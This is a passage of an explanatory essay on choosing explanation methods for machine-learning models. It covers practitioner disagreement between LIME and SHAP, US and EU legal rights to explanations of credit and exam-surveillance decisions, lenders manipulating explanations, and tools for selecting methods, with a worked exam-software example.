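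But a match doesn't always increase over-reliance. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an earlier study that highlighted only the parts of an explanation that agreed with the user's own reasons. Users agreed with the model more often overall but relied on it less when it was wrong. A lack of shared reasons may have warned them about bad predictions. However, such selection would be dangerous in an audit, because it could hide the printed label, which is the part of the explanation an auditor most needs to see.

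Experience does not reliably protect people from being misled. In one study reviewed by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, the most experienced participants gained more from predictions with explanations than from predictions alone, while the least experienced had the largest decline. Another study found no significant difference between groups. A plausible map therefore needs to be tested on the model, however experienced the reader is. In the mole example, a developer can digitally remove the ink and run the model again.

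## How practitioners choose, and what the law asks for

Data scientists also judge explanation methods partly by what looks right. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied what data scientists do when two methods explain the same prediction differently. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States for half an hour each. All 25 regularly used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients to understand their models and to explain them to customers and managers.

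Of the 25 interviewees, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Twenty-four ignored differences in the scores, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values measure different things. They typically compared the top five to ten features, their order and whether each feature counted for or against the prediction. One interviewee described a loan refusal with two conflicting explanations. In one method's explanation, a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the other's it counted against. The interviewee would trust the prediction only with the first explanation. That is reasonable, since a model that favours bankrupt applicants is probably faulty, but the interviewee can't tell from the disagreement which explanation is true of the model.

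Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position. If one method ranks debt, income and age highest and another ranks income, debt and years in the job highest, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0. For a network that sorts news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

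### How data scientists settle a disagreement

In a second study, 25 people each saw five pairs of explanations of a neural network's predictions. The network used seven features to predict a defendant's risk score for reoffending, as given by COMPAS, a program used in US courts. When participants thought two explanations disagreed, they said which, if either, they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7%.

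The most common reasons had little to do with evidence about this network:

- In 33% of cases, participants considered one method better in general, because of its theory, its stability or how recent the paper was.
- In 32%, one explanation matched their intuition better.
- In 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tables.

Choosing by intuition favors the explanation that seems more plausible, which may be the less faithful one. Having tabular data is a sound reason for the choice when the model is a decision tree, which has no usable gradients, but this model was a neural network, so gradient methods were also available. Theory is a better reason, but the uniqueness theorem behind SHAP doesn't determine what it means for a feature to be absent.

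The researchers also asked about disagreements in everyday work, which 14 of the 19 people who answered had encountered. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the disagreement, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The rules of thumb included how easy a method is to implement and how well its software package is documented. A method's availability in a good library therefore influences the choice, although the study doesn't show how often it is the deciding factor.

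Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of 14 practitioners (86%) used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do. Even if these 14 were a random sample of practitioners, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%.

The two studies also leave out many of the people who use explanations. The interviews included nobody from a hospital, and nobody from a public authority or a company outside the United States. In the second study, 13 of the 25 participants were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and five had never used explanation methods at work. Neither study included people who receive explanations, such as loan applicants.

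*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes another approach, training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. Developers can adjust the amount of disagreement like any other training setting. This may spare a team from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement produced by training is weak evidence of faithfulness. Two methods may agree because the model has become simpler around each input, or because training has fitted it to both methods. Only a separate test of faithfulness can distinguish these cases.

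### The reasons a US lender must give

When explanations of a model's decision conflict, a lender still has to decide what to tell the applicant. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's adverse-action notice to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. Saying that the applicant's score was too low or that the refusal followed internal policy isn't enough. Lenders generally list up to four reasons, such as card balances too high for the credit limits.

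This requirement favours a method that ranks named features for a single prediction. A counterfactual alone may identify the wrong features. The lender's model in the deletion test above gave an applicant 80 risk points, 6 of which came from her recent applications. If the lender refuses everyone above 75 points, she would have been approved with no recent applications. But those applications contributed the fewest points, so a notice that listed only them would leave out the principal reasons.

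Even the ranking of features depends on the baseline they are measured against. For this applicant, the loan amount ranks first against a baseline of zero, while debt ranks first against the average applicant. The notice has room for both because the model has only three features, but if it had 50, the choice of baseline could determine which four the applicant sees.

### What the EU Court of Justice requires

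The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. This rule may also apply to a company that only calculates credit scores. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an article by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox.

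Lawyers had long disputed whether the GDPR includes a right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court confirmed that it does. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and told her that the score gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

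Under the full judgment, available from the legal database BAILII, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data. The explanation must therefore be faithful. A reasonable-sounding description of a different calculation isn't enough, and the company would also have to explain why the two results differed. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so the company can't just hand over a complex formula or describe every step. A bank therefore can't comply just by sending applicants a long scoring table from an inherently interpretable model, or use a neural network's complexity as a reason not to explain its decisions.

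The Court of Justice of the European Union said that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, meaning one that states how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed counterfactuals for this purpose in 2017. The Court left the decision to the Vienna court but required that the customer be able to understand which of her data the company used. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them.

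A single counterfactual may not meet that second requirement. The 65-year-old applicant described earlier, for example, would learn that less debt would have been enough, but not that the model also used her age. The bank would be safer if it also listed the data the model used and showed how changes in the main features affect the result.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula and the value it had assigned to each of the customer's characteristics. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer could check the explanation. The Court did not adopt these demands. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The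 Court also ruled out national laws that exclude access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems. A person can invoke it if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. On her request, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR rule, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

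The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes credit scoring and software that monitors students for prohibited behaviour in tests, but not fraud detection. If an examiner fails a student after the software raises an alarm, the student could therefore ask the school for an explanation. The software's Shapley values would describe how it produced the alarm, but not why the examiner believed it, so a school that keeps only those values can't describe the main elements of the decision. Article 86 gives patients no right to an explanation when X-ray software counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, since medical devices fall under Annex I.

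In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some provisions but not Article 86. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives that date for all provisions that the amendment did not postpone.

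However, the right may have little practical effect until December 2027, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply yet. A bank could argue that its credit model isn't legally high-risk until that section applies. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

The second provision, Article 111(2), is harder for the applicant to overcome. It exempts organisations from the Act for high-risk systems already in service before the postponed rules begin, including every credit model in use today, unless their design changes significantly after that date. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. On this reading, Article 86 is formally in force, but a private bank could refuse most requests for now. A court could read the provisions differently.

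People may also not know they have a right to invoke. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026), the separate duty to inform people about the use of a high-risk system has a grace period. A rejected applicant can still rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

### When the explainer has something to hide

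Legal rights to an explanation matter most when someone wants to challenge a decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are least useful in these cases. When developers look for faults in their own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation, but a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who suspects discrimination has an incentive to choose an explanation she can't contest.

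The argument relies on the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision. The bank can then choose among several defensible explanations without stating anything false. Bordt and colleagues identify four things it can influence:

- **The method.** For one person in a dataset on income, exact SHAP gave the first feature a large score, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest.
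- **The settings.** These include LIME's kernel width and the distance measure in a counterfactual search. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals with a common black-box model.
- **The model.** A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but could have quite different SHAP values even where they agreed.
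- **The reference data.** SHAP compares a person with a set of other people, and the bank chooses that set.

The last choice can hide a feature's effect completely. Suppose a model adds 10 risk points for living in a certain district, which is home to a fifth of all applicants. A resident's address gets a marginal Shapley value of 8 when she is compared with all applicants, but 0 when she is compared only with her neighbours, because they all have the same 10 points. Both values are correct, but a bank accused of discriminating by district would benefit from reporting the second.

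The recipient can't detect such choices by reading the explanation. In an experiment on breast cancer data, Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier to 96% accuracy and another on random labels. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

The bank's interests sometimes align with the applicant's. A bank may gain a customer by giving accurate advice on how much debt to pay off, but it gains nothing by revealing that the applicant's address counted against her. The argument is therefore stronger against explanations used to detect discrimination than against advice on getting a loan.

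### Replies to the argument

A supervisor could require every lender to use the same method, settings and reference data. This would stop the bank from comparing an applicant only with her neighbours. Bordt and colleagues object that the bank could still influence the explanation by choosing among equally accurate models, but if it deploys a model that relies less on the applicant's address, a lower score for her address is accurate. The greater danger is a model that behaves differently on unrealistic inputs. Marginal Shapley values depend on such inputs, so the bank could change the explanations without changing any decision about a real person. The supervisor would therefore also have to test the model or prescribe a method that uses realistic inputs.

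Another reply is to disclose the code, settings and training data to an independent examiner. Bordt and colleagues accept that this rules out direct manipulation, but say that the examiner still has no correct explanation to compare with the bank's. That is true for a general question such as "Why did the model refuse?", but the examiner can check narrower claims, such as whether 4,000 euros less debt would have reversed the decision, or whether a Shapley value is correct for the stated reference data. Cryptographic proofs can extend some of these checks to models that stay secret.

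Independent examiners could also ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for example by submitting the same applications with different addresses and comparing the decisions. Bordt and colleagues recommend this because anyone with enough access to check an explanation can use that access to look for discrimination. They add that researchers still need to find out which legal requirements an examiner can check by querying a model.

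Direct tests are a good substitute for explanations in an audit, but they don't help an applicant decide whether to contest a bank's refusal. The EU Court of Justice considers helping people make that decision the main purpose of the right to an explanation. For example, if the bank recorded an applicant's debt as 24,000 euros when it is really 14,000, she needs to see the recorded figure before she can object. An audit of the whole model might never reveal that error.

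Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give lenders any discretion has to forbid black boxes and require inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained models. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this with an explainer who had something to hide. A lender with an additive model would still have to choose a comparison before it could identify the principal reasons.

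## Procedures for choosing a method, applied to one case

When explanations conflict, many data scientists choose between them by rules of thumb. Researchers have proposed several procedures to replace these rules. Some start from a user's question or the purpose of the explanation, while others use a program to measure the candidate methods on the team's own model. Developers have mostly demonstrated these procedures on examples, which shows that the procedures produce an answer but not that teams who use them choose better methods.

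### Questions, cards and guides

The simplest procedure is a question tree. In eXplego, the user answers two to five questions about the kind of explanation, its scope, the data and the model, and each path ends at one of 13 methods for tabular data. AI Explainability 360, a software library with 21 explanation methods, comes with a similar tree and also covers text, images and time series, according to *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods*. A tree by Retzlaff and colleagues includes inherently interpretable models, so a team can use it before choosing a model.

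A decision tree is quick to use, and anyone can retrace how it led to a method. But it leads to the same method for every model with the same answers to its questions, so it can't show whether that method is faithful to this particular network.

Documentation cards present the relevant facts in a standard format and leave the choice to the team. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets record what a method needs to run, how users interact with it, how usable its explanations are, what security risks it has and how researchers have validated it. *Saliency Cards*, by Boggust and colleagues, does something similar for saliency maps. Vermeire and colleagues designed a card that records what the people receiving the explanation need. The team still has to match those needs to methods, and Vermeire and colleagues found little research on how to do that.

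Innani and colleagues do the matching for one field. Their guide for computational pathology starts from five questions about a model that reads tissue images:

| Question | Recommended methods | Recommended check |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the model focus? | Grad-CAM, attention maps; LIME or RISE for closed models | Comparison with regions that experts marked, on several scanners and at several hospitals |
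| How much did each feature contribute? | Relevance propagation, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT; SHAP for named measurements such as cell density | Insertion and deletion tests, or remove and retrain |
| Does this region influence the decision? | Occlusion, RISE | The same tests, with realistic replacements |
| Why did the model decide this way, in clinical terms? | Concept scores, typical cases, counterfactuals | Comparison of the model's concepts with expert annotations |
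| What would flip the prediction? | Counterfactuals, similar training cases, trust scores | Separate similarity thresholds for each hospital and scanner |

The last row covers three problems. A counterfactual shows when a case is so close to the decision threshold that a small change would flip the prediction. Similar training cases with conflicting labels show that a case is ambiguous. A trust score, which measures the distance to labelled training cases, shows when a slide is unlike anything in the training data.

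The guide is more useful than a general decision tree because it pairs each method with a check. It is based on a review of more than 100 studies. The review generated no new data, so nobody knows yet whether pathologists who follow the guide choose better methods.

Innani and colleagues recommend reporting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method together, and treat agreement between them as stronger evidence. But that agreement can be misleading when features are redundant, because both methods can miss them. For the exam student at (1, 1), the gradient and occlusion both indicate that neither signal mattered. A team should therefore also remove several features at once.

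### Letting a language model choose

Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that users should not have to match questions with methods at all. Let E be the set of available methods and E*(ω) the methods that would resolve a user's uncertainty ω. The selection problem occurs when the method the user picks, ê, lies outside that set:

ê ∉ E*(ω)

The uncertainty ω includes why the person is asking. For example, a rejected applicant and a trainee loan officer may ask the same question about the same refusal, but the applicant needs a counterfactual, while the trainee may learn more from a global explanation.

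Their solution is a language model that classifies the question by type and runs the corresponding method. Users who know which method they want can still select it directly. The example design uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to route questions to four explanation methods for medical images. Vlases and Morrison have not tested whether this routing helps, and suggest comparing it with an interface that only offers the methods. They also suggest testing the premise that users choose badly.

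Routing is hardest for the most common question. If a student asks why the alarm went off, a router could reasonably pick either a gradient or Shapley values, and the two would give her opposite impressions. Vlases and Morrison suggest basing the router on a question bank, but they cite a study in which people using the bank found some questions hard to tell apart. They also consider having the router ask what the user wants to know before it chooses a method. Someone would still have to give the router a list of methods that are technically possible and faithful enough for the model.

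### Automated search

AutoXAI, which Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022) present in *Why Should I Choose You?*, tests methods on the team's own model and tunes their settings. It works in four steps:

1. The user chooses a question, a type of explanation and a weight for each desired property.
2. The program selects the methods and metrics that fit.
3. For each method, it tries a group of settings, measures the resulting explanations and uses the scores to choose the next settings to try.
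4. It ranks the results by their average weighted score, A = (1/c) Σ w_q × s_q, where c is the number of metrics, w_q the weight of metric q and s_q the scaled score on it.

Cugny and colleagues tried this with LIME and Kernel SHAP on neural networks for two diabetes datasets. They imagined a physician who gives faithfulness a weight of 2, robustness 1 and brevity 0.5. On the first dataset, which has ten features and 442 patients, LIME did best. The table shows its scores for explanations of three lengths.

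| Features in the explanation | Robustness | Faithfulness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
| 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |

The top-ranked explanation contains a single feature and is the least faithful of the three, although faithfulness has the largest weight. If the physician had given brevity a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.5, the explanation with three features would have ranked first. Few people could say which of these two weights matches their preferences. Cugny and colleagues sensibly advise the physician to look at explanations of different lengths before deciding.

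LIME's lead over Kernel SHAP also depends on the metric. The best Kernel SHAP explanation scored −0.287 on this dataset, and Cugny and colleagues suggest that the network made little use of interactions between features. But their faithfulness test multiplies the feature scores by small random changes in the input and compares the result with the real change in output. Even an exact Shapley value can fail this test on a linear model. For the applicant whose debt has a Shapley value of 0.24, the test would assume that another 1,000 euros of debt adds 0.24 to her risk, when it actually adds 0.01. A team that wants to compare a patient with the average patient would need a different test, and a different method might score best on it.

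o-MEGA, the claim-matching tool by Kriš and colleagues, also searches automatically. Five people marked the passages that justified each match between a post and a claim, which left 512 usable pairs. The tool then scored each method on faithfulness to the model and on plausibility, meaning agreement with the marked passages.

Occlusion had the highest average score, 0.819, followed by Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, with 0.797. Occlusion was slightly less faithful (0.963 against 0.967) but more plausible (0.675 against 0.627). Most methods scored above 0.94 for faithfulness, while plausibility scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.68, so differences in plausibility largely determined the ranking even though both criteria had the same weight. Gradient SHAP would rank above occlusion only if faithfulness had over 92% of the weight.

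That result may suit a fact-checker who wants readable highlights for correct matches. It is a poor guide for a developer looking for matches the model made for the wrong reasons, because a faithful explanation of such a match should highlight different text from what people marked.

In a comparison of search strategies, a guided search found the same highest-scoring configuration in 14 trials that an exhaustive search found in 35. The faster search is useful only if the score measures what the team needs.

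### Filtering 113 methods and combining ten rankings

The tool in *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* combines measurements that the user supplies. Its developers started from a list of 249 post-hoc methods and kept the 113 with available source code. The user filters these by data, type of model, scope, task and form of output, then uploads a table of measurements with a row for each remaining method and a column for each metric.

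The user can weight the metrics by rating each from 1 to 10, comparing them in pairs, or letting a formula called CRITIC calculate the weights from the table. Ten procedures then rank the methods using the same numbers. The simplest adds up the weighted scores, another measures how close each method is to an imaginary one with the best value on every metric, and a third penalises a method's worst weakness. The tool combines the rankings with a Borda count. With three candidates, first place in a ranking earns two points, second place one and last place none.

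In the first of three demonstrations, a social network wants to explain why an image classifier flagged a picture as hateful. The developers showed LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM explanations to 70 people aged 18 to 22, who rated statements about the explanations from 1 to 7. Pairwise comparisons produced the weights.

| What respondents rated | Weight | LIME | SHAP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.476 | 4.99 | 4.97 | 4.49 |
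| Understandability | 0.234 | 5.46 | 5.46 | 4.83 |
| Usefulness | 0.151 | 5.41 | 5.39 | 4.76 |
| Satisfaction | 0.088 | 5.47 | 5.60 | 4.81 |
| Informativeness | 0.053 | 5.33 | 5.23 | 4.80 |

LIME came first in all ten rankings and got 20 Borda points, compared with 10 for SHAP and 0 for Grad-CAM. But its weighted average is only 0.006 higher than SHAP's on a seven-point scale (5.223 versus 5.217). Trustworthiness has almost half the weight, and the difference between the two methods on it would disappear if one or two of the 70 people changed their answers by one point. The Borda count uses only the order, so LIME gets twice as many points as SHAP even though their averages are almost equal.

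The ten rankings all use the same ratings and weights, so they aren't independent evidence either. Their agreement shows that the choice of formula hardly mattered, but all ten would share any flaw in the ratings.

None of the five ratings measures faithfulness. Respondents rated an explanation's "trustworthiness" by whether it gave them more confidence in the model's decision. An explanation that exposed a faulty model should lower their confidence, as it did for the students who learned that a wolf classifier relied on snow, so it would get a lower rating. LIME also did poorly on faithfulness for images in Klein and colleagues' benchmark. The moderators may therefore have chosen an explanation that users like slightly more but that describes the classifier less accurately.

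The filter has problems too. In this case, the developers filtered for model-agnostic methods but included Grad-CAM, which their own list classifies as specific to convolutional networks. In the third case, which uses tabular data, the list would exclude two of the four candidates because it restricts SmoothGrad to images and integrated gradients to images and text. Both methods also work on neural networks for tabular data, so a user who trusted the filter could rule out suitable methods before comparing them.

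The second demonstration compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP on a random forest that predicts diabetes. An imaginary doctor uses CRITIC because she doesn't know how to weight 11 metrics. CRITIC gives a metric more weight if its scores vary between methods and correlate weakly with those of the other metrics. Representativeness, on which LIME scored 11 and both SHAP versions scored 10, got the largest weight, 0.227. Faithfulness got 0.127 and fidelity 0.083. A high weight can indicate that a metric adds different information, but it doesn't mean that the information matters to a doctor.

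TreeSHAP scored highest, with 19 points out of 20, and the choice is sound. It did at least as well as Kernel SHAP on all 11 metrics, so no weighting could put Kernel SHAP ahead. TreeSHAP also avoids Kernel SHAP's sampling error.

### What the reweighting test shows

The third demonstration uses data from an earlier study in which people assessed loan applicants with the help of LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. Seven of its 23 metrics describe qualities of the decisions, such as accuracy, speed and fairness, and the other 16 are answers to a questionnaire. Again, none measures whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

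With CRITIC weights, SHAP came first in nine of the ten rankings and first overall, with 29 Borda points to LIME's 20. The developers then changed the weights 20 times and repeated all ten rankings each time, which gave 200 results. LIME came first in 81.5% of them and SHAP in 15%, so the developers concluded that LIME was the more robust and reliable choice.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because of how the test changes the weights. It adds the same number δ to every weight and then rescales them so that they sum to 1:

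new weight = (w + δ) / (1 + 23δ)

The original weights run from 0.026 to 0.105, so the heaviest metric counts about four times as much as the lightest. Adding δ = 0.4 to each of these 23 small weights makes them nearly equal. The new weights run from 0.042 to 0.050, and equal weights would be 0.043.

Subtracting has a stranger effect. With δ = −0.4, every weight is negative before rescaling, and dividing by their negative sum makes them positive again in reverse order. The metric that mattered most now matters least. At δ = −0.105, the weight of decision accuracy falls from 0.105 to 0.0002. The published results, sorted by what happens to the weights, look like this:

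| δ | Effect on the weights | LIME first | SHAP first | SmoothGrad first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.400 to −0.105 (8 settings) | Order reversed | 73 | 0 | 7 |
| −0.063 | Order scrambled | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.021 | Differences increased | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.021 and 0.063 | Differences reduced | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.105 to 0.400 (8 settings) | Differences mostly removed | 75 | 5 | 0 |

Of LIME's 163 first places, 148 came from settings that reverse the user's priorities or mostly remove them. In the two settings closest to the original weights, −0.021 and 0.021, SHAP ranked first in 18 of 20 rankings. SHAP is therefore better for someone who accepts the CRITIC weights, and LIME is better for someone who thinks all 23 metrics matter about equally.

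Equal weights, however, would favor the questionnaire because its many questions account for 16 of the 23 metrics. It would get 70% of the total weight, compared with 57% under CRITIC. A more informative test would change one weight at a time by a modest amount and also vary the measurements within their margins of error.

### From a purpose to a list of properties

Krutský and colleagues avoid numerical weights. Their map leads from the use of a system and the audience of an explanation to some of the six properties listed at the start. Faithfulness is always on the list, and the team adds the properties from the rows that apply:

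| Use or purpose | Properties to add |
|---|---|
| The system affects safety | Robustness, verifiability |
| The system watches people | Intuitiveness |
| The system decides about access to rights or resources | Verifiability, actionability |
| The system influences behaviour | Actionability |
| A deployer checks decisions against its expertise | Robustness, verifiability |
| An affected person wants to know how to change a decision | Intuitiveness, actionability |
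| An auditor checks compliance with the law | Verifiability, scalability |
| A provider improves the model | Actionability, scalability |

A school that is considering software to detect cheating in exams needs faithful explanations of the software's decisions. Because the software monitors people, the explanations should also be intuitive. They should be robust and verifiable too, because the school wants to compare the decisions with its own experience of how students cheat before it uses the software.

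The result depends on which rows the school selects. A student accused of cheating wants to know what would have prevented the alarm, so her list would include actionability but not robustness or verifiability. The school could also argue that an alarm affects access to a degree, which would add actionability to its list. Krutský and colleagues place automated grading among the systems that affect such access, but treat exam surveillance as mainly a matter of watching people. They use this case to illustrate the map and do not report testing the map. The map's main benefit is that people without technical training can see where a priority came from and dispute it.

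### The exam software with a fixed network

If the school has to explain an existing convolutional network, it may only be able to use saliency maps. Krutský and colleagues call these maps interpretable, verifiable and potentially faithful, and would look for the most robust of the faithful ones.

The limitation is a practical one. A generative model could produce counterfactual images by redrawing a student so that she looks at the screen, but it might also change her expression or the lighting, and the examiner couldn't tell which change stopped the alarm. Concept scores are possible too if someone collects pictures for each concept. Saliency maps need neither a generative model nor concept pictures, so they are the obvious place to start.

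The map is only partly interpretable, because a bright patch over the eyes could mean that the network responded to the student's gaze, her glasses or her skin tone. A coarse method makes this ambiguity worse. If Grad-CAM divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid and the face is three cells wide, the map can't separate the eyes from the frame of the glasses.

This also weakens the claim that the maps are verifiable. An examiner expects a cheating detector to use the face, so she learns little from a map that marks it. She would learn more from a marked patch on a poster behind the student, because it would give her a reason to investigate. Checking the maps against the network is more reliable. The school can digitally remove the glasses, run the network again and see whether the score changes.

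"Can be faithful" is accurate, but the school has to find out which maps are. It could select a method in this order:

1. Exclude every method that needs more access than the vendor provides.
2. Exclude methods whose maps hardly change when the vendor replaces the network's weights with random numbers.
3. Run deletion tests on recordings from the school's own exams, with several realistic replacements, and set a minimum score for faithfulness.
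4. Among the methods that pass, choose the one whose maps change least between neighbouring video frames with nearly identical scores.

Klein and colleagues' results for images make Expected Gradients a reasonable first candidate and SmoothGrad a less obvious one, but the school still has to run the tests on this network.

The minimum score in the third step prevents high robustness from compensating for low faithfulness. Suppose one method scores 0.8 for faithfulness and 0.6 for robustness, while another, which draws almost the same map for every student, scores 0.5 and 1.0. With equal weights, the second method wins by 0.75 to 0.70, but a minimum faithfulness of 0.7 rules it out. Choosing the most robust method among the faithful ones, as Krutský and colleagues recommend, is therefore safer than using the weighted sums in AutoXAI and the multi-criteria tool.

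### The exam software with a free choice of model

If the school can still choose the model, Krutský and colleagues would start with counterfactuals, which they call faithful, verifiable and highly interpretable. They would then pick a robust way to generate counterfactuals and design the two-stage model to suit that method.

The two-signal score, with its alarm at 0.5, can serve as the second stage. For the student at (1, 1), the nearest counterfactual is just below (0.25, 0.25), and one query confirms that it stops the alarm. The counterfactual is therefore faithful to the second stage, but this faithfulness doesn't extend to the first. If the camera software mistakes a student's wheelchair headrest for a turned head, the counterfactual still describes the decision correctly, but the decision is based on a wrong measurement.

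Verifiability improves the most. An examiner can watch the recording, check whether the student turned away and whether anyone else was speaking, and correct a wrong value. This advantage comes from the named measurements, so she would have it even without a counterfactual.

The vendor should train the first stage only on labelled head positions, so that other information, such as whether the student wears glasses, does not leak into the head measurement.

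The evidence for "highly interpretable" is mixed. Counterfactual images did well with laypeople in one study, but Haag's meta-analysis found that counterfactuals and anchors did not measurably improve decisions. An examiner may find the explanation "no alarm if both signals had been below 0.25" easy to understand and still be no better at recognising false alarms. The school would have to test whether it helps its own examiners do so, using recordings where it knows whether the student cheated.

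Counterfactuals are not automatically robust, and the school has to decide which kind of robustness it needs. To compare the software with its own experience, it needs similar advice for similar students. The second stage provides this because the inputs that raise no alarm form a convex set. For a student at (1, 0.9), the nearest counterfactual lies just below (0.3, 0.2), and a change of 0.1 in one signal moves each target value by only 0.05. The version of the software that requires both signals lacks this property, so the school can get this kind of robustness through its choice of second stage, without a special search method.

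To avoid an alarm in her next exam, a student needs advice that still works after an update. If the vendor lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45, a student who follows the first advice and ends up just below (0.25, 0.25) will set off the alarm. A target of (0.2, 0.2) would still avoid it. But the more distant target is less useful to the school, because it doesn't show where the threshold was. The school could give students the safer target and use the nearest one for its own checks.

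Neither target helps a student much if she is disputing an alarm from an exam she has already taken. She needs the recorded values so that she can object that the second voice was a neighbour's television. Because the second stage is so simple, the school can give her the two measurements and the rule "the alarm goes off if they add up to 0.5 or more". These describe the second stage completely, and the counterfactual only illustrates it.

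The two-stage model may be less accurate, because two signals can't capture every way of cheating. The school can ask the vendor to run both models on the same labelled recordings and compare missed cheaters and false alarms separately. If the single network is not substantially better, the school would choose the two-stage model under Markus and colleagues' procedure for health care. If the single network is substantially better, the school could add measurements to the first stage, such as whether a phone is visible, and repeat the comparison before going back to saliency maps.
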